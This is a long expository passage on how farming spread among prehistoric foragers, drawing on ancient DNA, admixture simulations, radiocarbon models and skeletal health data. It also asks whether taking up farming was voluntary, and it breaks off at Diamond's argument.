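Foragers in Estonia and Latvia lived alongside Corded Ware herders for nearly a thousand years, but there is no sign that the foragers kept animals. In *Parallel worlds and mixed economies*, Oras, Tõrv and colleagues (2023) dated the bones of early livestock, compared chemical traces of diet in the bones of 49 people, and assembled results on the fats absorbed by 199 samples of pottery. Livestock appeared between about 2730 and 2490 BCE, always with Corded Ware people where the context was clear. Seven Corded Ware pots had clearly held milk products, but none of the foragers' pots clearly had.

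The Corded Ware herders, rather than the foragers, may have changed their ways. About a third of the Corded Ware pots that Oras and colleagues could test had held fish or other food from the water. A Corded Ware man buried at Ardu in Estonia grew up on food from the land but ate more from rivers or the sea as an adult. Domestic animals did not dominate the bones at Estonian and Latvian sites until around 1000 BCE.

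Farming also came late farther south along the coast. *Diet, cuisine and consumption practices of the first farmers* puts its arrival 1,500 to 2,500 years later than in neighbouring regions to the south. It suggests this was because the land was poor for crops and livestock but full of game and fish. People there kept animals for well over a thousand years before they began growing crops in about 1300 BCE.

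Ignorance probably doesn't explain any of this. *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe* reports that foragers in Denmark and northern Germany probably got milk products, perhaps cheese or something similar, by exchange with farmers before they had livestock or any farmer ancestry. Migrants from central Europe later brought farming to southern Scandinavia, about 4000 BCE.

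### Farther afield

The same range of outcomes appears elsewhere. The largest farming migration in Africa began near the present border of Nigeria and Cameroon some 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. Bantu-speaking farmers spread from there through much of central, eastern and southern Africa. Their descendants thousands of kilometres away still have mostly western African ancestry, so people clearly moved. The migrants also took in foragers on the way, including a great many in parts of the far south.

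The Khoekhoe of southern Africa are closer to a case of adoption. Their ancestors kept sheep from about 2,000 years ago, and later cattle. Most of their ancestry comes from southern African foragers, and a smaller part from eastern African herders. As in Tunisia, a limited number of newcomers seem to have brought the animals, and local people took up herding without growing crops.

In the Pacific, the Austronesian expansion carried farming by boat from Taiwan through the islands of Southeast Asia. The first people to settle Vanuatu and Tonga, about 3,000 years ago, had almost no ancestry from New Guinea, although their forebears had sailed past it. Farming spread here almost entirely by migration. Most of the migration beyond the Solomon Islands was onto uninhabited land, where there were no foragers to take up farming or be replaced.

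### What the adopters had in common

In most cases of adoption, the land favoured foragers. River deltas, northern forests and the dry Maghreb offered plenty of wild food, poor ground for wheat, or both. This may have given foragers less reason to change and farmers less reason to move in. Having fewer farmers move in would by itself preserve local ancestry, even if the foragers in these regions were no quicker to learn than foragers anywhere else. The exception is central Anatolia, where foragers took up farming while people were still domesticating the crops and animals, before farmers had a full set to take with them.

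These foragers also had long contact with farmers. About a thousand years passed between the arrival of farmers on the loess and the first mixed economies in the Dutch wetlands, and the people of Girmeler dealt with villagers to the east for many centuries. This gave foragers time to learn a difficult skill and to intermarry with farmers. But long contact was not enough by itself, as the Estonian and Latvian foragers show.

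What foragers adopted also differed from place to place. Those in Tunisia kept animals without growing crops, those in Morocco grew barley, and those in Latvia took up pottery and, for a long time, nothing else. Foragers seem to have been able to adopt only parts of farming. In the wetlands, communities lived on fish, game and a little grain for well over a thousand years, which is hard to describe as a brief stage on the way to full farming. These communities are hard to classify as either adopters or non-adopters.

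This picture may be biased, because partial adoption by people with mostly local ancestry is easier to recognise. Where local people took up the full farming package and also married incoming farmers, the result would look like a farming population that had absorbed some foragers, and geneticists would probably describe it that way.

### How much local ancestry proves

In simulations by LaPolice and colleagues, farmers who multiplied and moved could end up with mostly local ancestry. The same can happen in a single village. Suppose a family of herders settles in Tunisia, and all its descendants marry local people. The first children of these marriages have 50% foreign ancestry and the fourth generation has about 6%, yet each descendant could have learned herding from a parent. A village with 92% local ancestry might therefore consist of foragers who had copied their neighbours, or of families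 who had passed herding from parent to child since the first migrants arrived.

The strongest evidence that foragers learned farming comes from people with no detectable farmer ancestry, such as the mother and daughter at Nieuwegein and the earlier people at Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa. It would take many generations of intermarriage for a migrant's ancestry to become undetectable, so these people show that farming, or parts of it, could enter a community whose members had no recent farmer ancestors. The evidence from the Netherlands is a little weaker, because other members of the same culture had farmer mothers or grandmothers who could have done the teaching.

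Even a clear case of foragers learning to farm does not show that learning drove the spread of farming. The foragers at Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa in Morocco learned from migrants who had already brought seed and animals across the strait. Someone who had only the genomes from that site would have concluded that farming arrived as an idea. The wetland foragers also had farmers living on the loess to the south for centuries before they took up any farming.

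## What became of the foragers who did not farm

Foraging ended almost everywhere in Europe, and writers often say that farmers replaced foragers. These writers may mean ancestry turnover, in which most of a region's later people descend from people who lived elsewhere. They may mean that farming spread because farming families grew and moved, as LaPolice and colleagues do when they attribute the spread to farmer migration and "demographic replacement". Or they may mean that foragers dwindled because farmers took their land and game.

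A decline in foragers is direct evidence about whether a group could refuse to farm only if competition with farmers caused it. The ancestry of a valley's population can change after foragers have already left, and farming families can multiply while every forager joins them.

Farmers may have replaced foragers in some parts of the western Mediterranean without competing with them. *Potential interactions between Mesolithic hunter-gatherers and Neolithic farmers in the Western Mediterranean* compares the dates of the last forager sites with those of the first farming sites. In some areas the forager sites end nearly 200 years before the farming sites begin, so farmers would have had no one to compete with. In western Languedoc and northern Catalonia the gap is less than a century, and no dated sites clearly place both groups in the same territory at the same time. The study likens this to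 musical chairs, with farmers soon occupying places that foragers were leaving. Forager camps are easy to miss, so some of these gaps may appear only because later camps have not been found.

### How every forager could join and leave little trace

Suppose a region has 1,000 foragers and 5,000 farmers, and every forager joins the farmers and has as many children as they do. Foragers then contribute one-sixth, or about 17%, of later people's ancestry. If farmers outnumber foragers by twenty to one, the ratio LaPolice and colleagues assumed, the foragers' share is 1/21, or about 5%. A geneticist would find that 83% of the ancestry had changed in the first case and 95% in the second, although every forager had survived and had descendants.

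Real figures are often in this range. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* puts the ancestry of mixed Neolithic people at roughly 80% farmer and 20% forager. That is close to the one-sixth forager share that a complete merger at five farmers to one forager would produce, but it doesn't show that all the foragers joined. The share would also be one-sixth if farmers had been only two and a half times as numerous and half the foragers had joined them while the other half died childless.

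When foragers take up farming matters as much as how many do. Suppose 20 farmers arrive in a valley that can feed 100 foragers or 500 farmers. If all 100 foragers take up farming at once, they make up 83% of the 120 farmers, and 83% of the ancestry is still forager when the descendants of both groups fill the valley. If all 100 wait until there are 500 farmers, their share is only 17%.

When foragers join farmers at the advancing front, forager ancestry builds up as farming spreads from valley to valley. The first farmers of central Europe had very little forager ancestry, so few foragers can have joined at the front. These first farmers' DNA is much weaker evidence about foragers who joined later, once farmers had filled the land.

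Farmers did not necessarily inherit their forager ancestry from local foragers. In the simulations of *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA*, central European farmers at the end of the Neolithic got 8.6% of their ancestry from local foragers and 64.9% from foragers elsewhere in western Europe. The second figure is far higher than estimates made directly from ancient genomes.

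### A model of two populations on the same land

Tsoupas and colleagues used DNA to study how farmers and foragers interacted along the Danube route. They had 67 high-quality genomes, 16 from foragers and 51 from farmers, from 17 sites between Anatolia and central Europe. They simulated the spread of farming on a map divided into squares 100 kilometres wide, each of which could hold both a forager population and a farmer population. In every 25-year generation, the simulated farmers multiplied, moved, competed with foragers and absorbed some of them. The simulation generated DNA for people at the places and dates of the real skeletons, and the researchers looked for the runs that best matched the real genetic differences.

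They compared six scenarios for the admixture rate, the fraction of contacts between the two groups that brought forager genes into the farming population:

1. The rate was the same everywhere and at all times.
2. It was higher farther from Anatolia.
3. It started at zero when farmers reached a place and rose for as long as foragers remained there.
4. It rose both with time and with distance from Anatolia.
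5. It was lower farther from Anatolia.
6. It rose in each place for a limited time and then levelled off, and it could differ between the southeast and the northwest.

The sixth scenario had a posterior probability of 0.77, so if one of the six is right, the odds are about three to one that it is this one. The probability was still 0.70 when the researchers excluded the skeletons from Lepenski Vir, a site on the Danube in Serbia where it is hard to tell foragers from farmers. When they compared only the other five scenarios, the third was the most probable, but only at 0.43. So the evidence that mixing increased over time is reasonably good. The researchers could not tell whether mixing also varied with distance, partly because the older farmer skeletons tend to come from places nearer Anatolia.

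In the best-fitting scenario, the admixture rate rose from zero to about 5%. The increase lasted about 70 generations, or 1,750 years, but the data are consistent with anything from 2 to 136 generations. The model does not distinguish between foragers who took up farming, those whom farmers absorbed, and children of mixed couples. Still, if mixing did increase for centuries, there must have been foragers for the farmers to mix with during that time. Many of them would have joined the farmers late, when their ancestry made the least difference.

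The researchers estimated that the farmers' effective population size was about five times the foragers', with a likely range of three to seven. Effective size is the number of breeding people who would produce the observed genetic diversity in an idealised population, so it is only a rough guide to how many people there were. The model's starting assumptions also allowed only ratios between about 2.7 and 8.9. A complete merger would leave 25% forager ancestry at a ratio of three to one and 12.5% at seven to one.

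In the north, the competition coefficient came out at roughly 0.15 to 0.33. This number, *α*, compares the room that one farmer takes from the foragers with the room that one more forager would take. In the standard equation for two competing populations, the number of foragers, *H*, changes at the rate

*dH/dt* = *r* · *H* · (1 − (*H* + *αF*)/*K*)

Here *F* is the number of farmers, *K* is the number of foragers the land could feed if there were no farmers, and *r* is the foragers' growth rate on nearly empty land. If *α* is 0, the two groups live on entirely different resources. If *α* is 1, an extra farmer crowds the foragers as much as an extra forager does. Tsoupas and colleagues interpret a value of about 0.2 to mean that the groups had about a fifth of their resources in common, and describe the competition as limited.

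Even limited competition from farmers can eliminate foragers. If there are five times as many farmers as the number of foragers the land could feed, and *α* is 0.2, then *αF* equals *K*. The farmers take up all the room the foragers had, and the forager population shrinks towards zero. If *α* were 0.1, about half the foragers could stay indefinitely. The estimate therefore implies that the foragers would slowly disappear rather than keep a secure niche.

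But like the simulation by LaPolice and colleagues, this model cannot show that competition made real foragers disappear. Tsoupas and colleagues kept only the runs in which foragers died out by the end but lasted long enough to match the latest forager skeletons. About 96% of runs failed these and similar checks on place and date. The checks exclude low values of *α*, at which foragers would still be around, and high values, at which they would have vanished too soon. The researchers had also narrowed the range of *α* to 0.15–0.37 after trial runs, so the DNA itself added little. They had no forager skeletons from south of a line through southern Serbia and assumed an *α* of 1 there, which is why foragers disappear faster in that area in the simulations.

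### How long foragers lasted

*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar model to radiocarbon dates from three regions of about 50,000 square kilometres each. It uses the number of dates from forager sites and from farming sites as a rough measure of each population. One region was Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, where rice farmers arrived from Korea in the first millennium BCE.

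| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Foragers disappear after |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Spain | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 458 years | 735 years |

In more than half of the Danish runs, some foragers remained at the end of the period studied, so the last of them may have lasted longer than the table suggests.

The equations allow farmers to survive alone, foragers to survive alone, or both to survive indefinitely, depending on how fast each group grows and how much it loses through contact with the other. In one set of calculations, with moderate and equal losses on both sides, foragers could survive beside farmers if the forager population could grow by more than 1.5% a year. The median estimates of forager growth were below 1% in all three regions, so slow growth may have been the foragers' main weakness. For these regions, however, Cortell-Nicolau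 and colleagues considered only outcomes in which farmers survived.

Their model also uses a very broad definition of loss. Its "mortality" covers deaths from fighting and disease, deaths that followed when farmers burned or cleared hunting grounds, and departures, so a forager who left Denmark and lived to old age elsewhere would count as a casualty of farming.

The Neolithic people buried in the Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, fell into two groups by diet, one that ate like farmers and one that ate like foragers, according to *2000 years of parallel societies in Stone Age Central Europe* (2013). Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Hunter-gatherers and immigrant farmers lived together for 2,000 years in Central Europe* (2013) reports that the foragers stayed close to the farmers for some 2,000 years, ate a lot of fish, and gave up their way of life only about 5,000 years ago.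 Forager women sometimes married into farming communities, but the researchers found no maternal lines from farmers among the foragers. In the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, women had moved from farming communities into forager ones.

The Blätterhöhle foragers eventually died out or took up farming, and the bones do not show which. Evidence of such late foragers is rare in central Europe, so nobody knows how many such communities existed. The most recent forager genome that Tsoupas and colleagues used also comes from this cave, so the long coexistence in their model is based partly on the same few people.

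Contact between foragers and farmers varied widely. *Interactions between earliest Linearbandkeramik farmers and central European hunter gatherers* describes people with both farmer and forager ancestry at Brunn, in Austria, at the very beginning of farming in the region. By contrast, Simões, Peyroteo-Stjerna and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic ancestry and social dynamics of the last hunter-gatherers of Atlantic France*, found no farmer ancestry in the last foragers there, although some of them may have lived at the same time as farmers in neighbouring regions. These foragers lived in small communities, but they found partners in other forager groups and avoided inbreeding.

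### Refuges and returns

Foragers lasted longest in the east and north. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* maps a "great divide" from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of this line, farmer ancestry largely replaced local forager ancestry between about 8,700 and 5,900 years ago. East of it, as in the Latvian and Ukrainian graves, forager ancestry prevailed until about 5,000 years ago. In the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine, *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* finds that the same population continued for 4,000 years, to the end of the Neolithic.

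These people had farmers to their west for well over a thousand years without taking up farming or losing their land. Distance and climate may have protected them better than anything they did themselves. That protection ended when the steppe migrants crossed the divide. Steppe ancestry spread through most of Europe within a thousand years, about three times as fast as Anatolian ancestry had.

In Sweden, foragers persisted within reach of established farmers. Around 3300 BCE, about 700 years after farming reached southern Scandinavia, settlements in eastern central Sweden became concentrated on the coast, and people there relied increasingly on the sea. Archaeologists call them the Pitted Ware culture, after the pits that decorate their pots. *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region* reports that they still had the ancestry of earlier foragers, while farmers in the same part of Sweden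 descended mainly from central European farmers. This suggests that the Pitted Ware people were not farmers who had gone back to fishing, even though their pots were shaped like those of local farmers.

The Pitted Ware people even expanded into Denmark. Two men with similar ancestry died there about 5,200 years ago, some 700 years after farmers had taken over the country, and Pitted Ware settlements appeared in the north and east soon afterwards. People in these settlements combined seafood with some farm products. Foragers' descendants could evidently still expand into farmed land, at least along a productive coast.

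Some farmers gave up part or all of their farming. Tsoupas and colleagues note that some of the farmers who came to Lepenski Vir seem to have taken up fishing. According to Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, some communities in Japan went back to foraging for a time as rice farming spread from Kyushu. There may have been many more such episodes, because radiocarbon dates are usually too few to reveal them. People who could go back to foraging still had the land and skills for it, which suggests that farming had not yet made foraging impossible in those places.

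### The turnover in Denmark

Farmers lived south of the Baltic for about a thousand years before farming entered Denmark. Foragers in Denmark therefore had plenty of time to watch their neighbours, which made it a promising place to look for foragers who had learned to farm. In *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) tested whether foragers there had taken up farming, using the DNA of 100 people who lived there over a span of 7,300 years.

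For the first 4,500 years or so, the foragers' tools changed several times and they ate more and more seafood, but their ancestry stayed the same. About 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation changed together. The new people got most of their protein from crops and livestock, and pollen from a lake on the island of Zealand shows that the old forest shrank as they cleared it.

These farmers had 10–35% forager ancestry, more than most farmers in Europe, but they had brought nearly all of it with them. In the earliest farmers, the mixing had happened before they reached Denmark. Only some of the farmers, mostly those who lived after about 5,400 years ago, had ancestry from Denmark's own foragers, and it made up less than about 10%.

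This is less than the 17% that a complete merger would leave if there were five farmers to each forager. Many foragers therefore probably left no descendants in Denmark, unless farmers outnumbered them much more heavily or kept arriving in large numbers later. It seems unlikely that farmers outnumbered them so heavily at first, because the coast was rich in fish and shellfish and seems to have supported a dense forager population.

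A few foragers changed their way of life. A man buried at Dragsholm between about 5,950 and 5,650 years ago had only forager ancestry, but he had a farmer's diet and grave goods. Someone else with forager ancestry chewed a piece of birch pitch on the island of Lolland at about the same time and left DNA in it. Allentoft and colleagues say they do not know how the rest of the foragers disappeared. Some may have survived for a while in small pockets, and others may have taken up farming.

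There are too few skeletons to show whether the last foragers lasted for decades or centuries. The radiocarbon estimate of more than 700 years depends on which sites count as forager sites, which can be hard to decide. People continued to use many of the old coastal shell heaps in the first centuries of farming, and some of these people may have kept animals elsewhere.

Before that, the foragers had kept their territory for a thousand years. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that there may have been too many of them for farmers to move in easily, and that they may have been used to fighting and able to defend their land. A change in climate that made farming easier in the north could explain why the delay ended, but researchers disagree about whether the climate changed. If it did, refusing to farm was workable in Denmark for about forty generations, then became unworkable for a reason unrelated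 to the foragers' own decisions.

### The farmers' own losses

To show that foragers disappeared because they did not farm, one also needs to know how farmers fared, and many fared badly. About 7,000 years ago, a crisis among the Linear Pottery farmers of central Europe left massacre sites, mass graves and many abandoned settlements. These massacre sites are evidence of a disaster in farming communities, although farmers probably also killed foragers in some places. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the farmers' losses may have contributed to the later rise in forager ancestry.

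Disease also affected both foragers and farmers. A forager who lived in Latvia between 3350 and 3100 BCE carried plague. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related strain of about the same age in a farming community 50 kilometres north of Paris. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues allow that infections from farmers may have killed many foragers, but one infected forager is weak evidence for this.

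The farming community near Paris buried 316 people in a stone-lined tomb at Bury over two periods. Seersholm and colleagues obtained usable genomes from 132 of them. The first burials date from about 3200–3100 BCE and include several large families, one spanning five generations, and an unusually high number of young people. Burials then stopped for a time. The later group, who used the tomb until about 2470 BCE, had on average more than 80% of their ancestry from a population in Iberia, and none of them was closely related to anyone in the first group.

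The researchers simulated a single continuous population to test whether the second group could simply be descendants of the first. The simulated people shared DNA in a pattern that did not overlap with that of the real people. The researchers conclude that farmers from southern France and Iberia largely replaced the local farmers after about 2900 BCE, although some local people may have joined them.

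It is not clear what happened to the first community. Forest grew back in the region between 2900 and 2500 BCE, a sign that people had abandoned fields and pastures. Three of the 74 people sampled from the first group had plague, and so did one of the 51 from the second. This rate is low compared with the 28% at one Swedish tomb, and the cases were not concentrated in the last generations before burials stopped. But an epidemic that killed most of the community might have left nobody to bury the victims in the tomb. Two of the dead at Bury had louse-borne relapsing fever, which kills 15–40% of untreated patients and has often accompanied war and famine.

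Seersholm and colleagues suggest that populations had already fallen across much of northwestern Europe before neighbouring groups moved in. If so, the newcomers at Bury did not need to outcompete anyone. The first families at Bury were farmers, so a refusal to farm cannot explain what happened to them. Some forager populations could also have fallen before farmers occupied their land.

Denmark's first farmers lasted only about a thousand years. People with steppe ancestry began to arrive about 4,800 years ago, and later Danes got 60–85% of their ancestry from the steppe and only 3–18% from Scandinavia's earlier farmers. Allentoft and colleagues suggest violence, plague and an earlier fall in population as possible reasons for the replacement. Bone chemistry shows no clear change in diet, so the newcomers apparently ate much the same food as the farmers they replaced.

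## Whether taking up farming was voluntary

A forager who took up farming may have chosen it freely, misjudged it, or had no alternative. DNA can't distinguish these cases. Evidence about work, health and family size helps more because it shows farming's benefits and drawbacks. It suggests that adding a few crops to a forager's diet was often sensible, but that the drawbacks of living almost entirely by farming outweighed the benefits for many of the people who ended up doing it.

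### What a voluntary choice requires

A choice to farm was voluntary, in the sense that matters for the compulsion claim, if it met three conditions:

- An acceptable alternative. People who could go on foraging and eat reasonably well had one. People whose hunting grounds had become someone else's fields did not.
- Some grasp of the consequences. Nobody could have foreseen cities or kings, but a person choosing to farm should have had a rough idea of the work and the risk of hunger.
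- Freedom to go back. If farming disappointed them, people could return to foraging without starving or fighting for the land.

People were compelled to take up farming if they had no acceptable alternative, whether because of drought or because of their neighbours. If they had an alternative but badly misjudged the consequences, adoption was a mistake. Being able to go back is less essential to a voluntary choice, since people can freely take a step they know is final. But it matters a great deal for their children, who have to live with a decision they didn't make.

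How people fared after taking up farming doesn't settle whether they chose it, because people sometimes freely choose things that harm them and sometimes benefit from things forced on them. Still, if farming had brought a large loss that was easy to foresee, it would be hard to believe that many people chose it.

### More work for the same food

Economists often explained farming as an ordinary technical improvement that let people produce more food with less work. Samuel Bowles, an economist, tested this in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011). He used records of recent foragers, and of recent farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land, to estimate

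calories per hour = calories left to eat / (hours of field work + hours of processing)

A cereal harvest provides calories only from the grain left after husking, losses to rot and pests in storage, and setting aside seed for the next year. Husking and grinding can take half of a cereal farmer's working time or more.

Foraging yielded an average of 1,662 kilocalories per hour and farming 1,041, or 63% as much. Bowles then allowed for the risk of bad harvests, which is greater for people who depend on one or two crops, and for the long wait between sowing and eating. These adjustments lowered the ratio to 58–59%.

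The real gap may have been wider, because recent farmers had metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly lived on land that farmers didn't want. The first farmers did have more land to choose from, so Bowles raised the farming returns by about 8%. The weak point is the forager data, which vary so much that the difference fell just short of statistical significance in one of his two tests. His result is good evidence that early farming wasn't much more productive per hour than foraging, and weaker evidence that it was 40% less productive.

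These are averages, but a forager deciding whether to plant something would have compared the plot's yield with that of the foraging it replaced. Suppose a family's best hours of foraging bring in 2,500 kilocalories each and its worst hours 600. A plot that yields 1,000 per hour of work gives the family more food if it replaces the worst hours, but less if it replaces the best. Bowles therefore finds it easy to explain why foragers would farm a little, but hard to explain why they would then give up nearly all their foraging.

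In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues compared camps of the Agta, a people of the northern Philippines who live by fishing, hunting and gathering, and increasingly by working on farms. The researchers recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing at four times each day. Adults spent about a third of daylight hours at leisure, but less in camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work. The researchers estimated that the share of time spent at leisure would be about 15 percentage points lower in a camp where such work made up 80% of work outside camp than in one where people only foraged.

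Women lost most of this leisure, about 22 percentage points on the same comparison, and the change for men was too small to distinguish from chance. If early farming was similar, the people who decided that a household would farm may not have done most of the extra work.

Dyble and colleagues stress that the Agta are an imperfect guide to prehistory. They mostly work in other people's rice fields, which are far more productive than the first farmers' plots. They also trade about half of their meat and fish to farmers, often for rice. A kilogram of fish buys about a kilogram of rice, which has about three and a half times as many calories. Part of their leisure may therefore depend on having farmers nearby.

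### Shorter farmers

In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos edited a collection of regional studies of ancient skeletons. Most found that health got worse after people took up farming. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, work in the 1980s linked farming with shorter adults and more bone disease, and later studies have largely confirmed this. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some other regions people stayed about the same height or grew taller.

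Height is a useful measure of childhood health because hunger and illness stunt growth. But it also depends heavily on genes, and in Europe the population changed along with the diet. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply with the arrival of farming. A short farmer in Germany might have eaten well but inherited his height from short Anatolian ancestors.

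In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two effects. For 167 European skeletons, they compared height estimated from the limb bones with height predicted from DNA. Relative to this prediction, the 46 Neolithic people were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than the 23 earlier foragers. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur about 4% of the time.

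When the researchers also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, which chance would produce about 12% of the time. They consider this an overcorrection because it partly counts the same genetic effect twice. But their genetic scores explained only about 8% of the variation in height, so the first method may not have removed all of the ancestry effect.

An earlier study by Cox and colleagues, which Marciniak and colleagues discuss, found no drop in height. The average height of 1,159 skeletons and the average genetic scores for height of 1,071 people were both similar before and after farming arrived. This sample is much larger than the one Marciniak and colleagues used, but the bones and the DNA mostly came from different people. Together, the two studies suggest that poor nutrition or disease made early European farmers a few centimetres shorter at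 most.

Other marks on the bones are harder to interpret. Eighteen Neolithic people had skulls and teeth complete enough to check for three signs of stress, mostly from childhood, and 14 of them had at least one. So did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when height had recovered. Only five foragers had remains complete enough to check, too few for a comparison. Lesions also take time to form, so a child who dies quickly may leave a healthy-looking skeleton.

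In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in central and southeastern Europe. They describe impaired growth after the transition, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay that uses farming to warn about AI, refers to around ten thousand years of greatly worsened health and lifespans. European heights support a long period of somewhat worse health, but not such a severe decline.

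These studies also mostly compare two different peoples. The first European farmers descended mainly from migrants, so their skeletons show little about how local foragers fared when they switched. The cause of the ill health also affects what anyone could have known in advance. Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that early farmers may have been sick because they lived close to one another and their animals, rather than because farming was a worse way to get food. A family that planted a few plots beside its camp would have faced neither crowding nor close contact with animals. By the time a village was crowded enough to make people ill, the families who first planted there could have been dead for centuries.

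### More births and more deaths

If farming made people less healthy, it is puzzling that farmers multiplied. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, looked for an explanation among the Agta, who are hunter-gatherers. Blood tests of 345 people showed more viral and worm infections in settled camps, and child mortality was 63% higher for mothers in permanent camps than for those in temporary ones. But women who were more settled, or who took part in cultivation, had enough additional births to end up with more surviving children.

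Suppose, for example, that mobile women have six children on average and lose a quarter of them, so 4.5 survive. Settled women have eight and lose 40%, so 4.8 survive. Settled women lose more than twice as many children, 3.2 against 1.5, but the settled population still grows faster. If the children of settled people also settle, settled life will spread by replacement even though it brings families more grief.

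A much larger study of 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies supports only part of this (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024, *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*). It found no clear difference in children per woman between societies that anthropologists classify as foragers (4.6), simple farmers (5.6) and intensive farmers (4.1), as the margins of error were wide and overlapped. Within societies, women who did more farming tended to have more children, but not everywhere. The difference was modest, about a third of a child for a typical difference in the share of their work that was farming.

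So farming can raise fertility, but it doesn't always. Living people are also a doubtful guide to the past, because schooling and paid work tend to lower birth rates and few societies are now free of either. Officials and missionaries have pressed the Agta to settle and farm since Spanish colonial times, so their settled camps are not a clear example of people choosing to settle.

### Why people farmed anyway

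Farming arose in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and *Unravelling domestication* concludes that no single cause can explain all these cases. Researchers have proposed explanations with very different implications for whether people took up farming freely.

The simplest explanation is that farming brought real gains, at least small, local ones. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the move from gathering wild grasses to growing domesticated cereals as a series of small steps, each giving people a little more control over their food. Someone who scattered seed near a camp would know by the next harvest whether it had been worth the effort, and could stop if it hadn't. Such a step meets all three conditions. But domestication took thousands of years, and nobody in the Fertile Crescent could have known where the steps would lead. European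 foragers could judge better because they could see a working village nearby. Small gains would best explain adoption where people took up a few crops or animals while wild food was still plentiful, and went on combining farming with foraging for a long time.

A gain of this kind can also become a trap. More food lets more children survive, the population grows until it uses up the extra food, and people then have to work harder than their ancestors did just to eat. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 500 farmers. If 100 foragers take up farming and their population grows by 1% a year, it will reach 500 in about 160 years. A single family could then go back to foraging if few others did, but if everyone did, four in five would have to leave or starve. This population ratchet makes farming a necessity for the descendants, even if the founders took it up freely or by mistake.

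The ratchet holds only if people have nowhere else to go and cannot reduce their numbers gradually. Early on, both conditions often failed. *Spread of the cycles* describes the first switch to farming as reversible and notes that people in historical times went back from farming to foraging. If the ratchet kept people farming, such returns should become rarer as a region fills up and more common after an epidemic or a war empties it.

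Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi proposed in 2013 that farming and private property arose together. Mobile foragers usually share food, and a forager would have had little reason to spend months clearing and weeding a plot if the whole camp could eat the harvest. Claiming a herd of wild gazelles would have been hopeless, but crops, houses and tame animals are much easier to mark off and defend. Farming therefore made private property practical, which in turn made farming worthwhile. Bowles told WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) that, by his calculations, farming "was not a bargain". Its link with property would explain why people took it up without getting more food per hour.

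On this account, a household that kept its own harvest may have farmed willingly. Its neighbours had less choice, because every plot it fenced off was land they could no longer use. Their losses could grow over time. *The economics of early inequality* describes how, between about 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, mostly egalitarian bands gave way to societies in which elites controlled access to land. Archaeologists can test the property account by checking when granaries moved from shared spaces into individual houses. If the account is right, this should have happened at about the time people began to depend on crops. If it happened many centuries later, property can't have been what made farming worthwhile.

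Status is another possible motive. The archaeologist Brian Hayden has argued that ambitious people first grew crops for feasts, which won them followers and put their guests in debt. If so, the hosts took up farming freely and knew what they would get from it. Their guests were under social pressure to produce more so that they could repay a feast with an equally good one, though they could perhaps have accepted a lower standing instead. If Hayden is right, the earliest crops should be luxuries or ingredients for beer, grown where food was plentiful and where archaeologists also find large cooking pits. Evidence that the earliest crops were staples grown where food was scarce would count against his explanation.

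Hunger may have forced foragers to plant crops if hunters had killed off the large game or the climate had turned against wild plants. In that case, the prey in their rubbish heaps should get smaller and scarcer before the first crops appear. Some evidence counts against hunger as a general cause, since forager populations seem to have been falling, and the climate getting better for crops, when people first took up farming. But it clearly happens in some cases. One Agta group of fewer than 300 people, on the San Ildefonso peninsula, went from mobile foraging in the forest to landless village labour in less than fifty years, after roads, deforestation and immigration had changed the land around them.

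In that case the pressure came from other people, as it may have in prehistory. Bowles suggests that farmers had reason to arm themselves, because stored grain and livestock attract raiders, and that they had the numbers to use those arms against their neighbours. Foragers who took up farming to keep their land were compelled to do so, even if nobody attacked them. Archaeologists would expect to find evidence that such foragers lost territory, built defences or died violently before they adopted farming. If signs of conflict appear only afterwards, the fighting may have been a result of farming.

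Several of these explanations could apply to one valley at different times. A few families might plant crops for a small gain, and their descendants might multiply and clear the forest. The last foragers nearby would then take up farming because the deer had gone. An archaeologist who dated only the arrival of wheat would see one event and miss that the last people to take up farming, unlike the first, had not chosen it freely.

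### Diamond's argument

The geographer Jared Diamond made the best-known argument that foragers had no lasting choice. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he argued that farming feeds far more people from the same land, and that these larger populations developed better weapons and carried diseases to which foragers had little resistance. Where land was suitable for farming, farmers therefore displaced foragers, or foragers survived by taking up farming themselves. Foragers lasted into modern times only where deserts, seas or an unsuitable climate kept farmers out.

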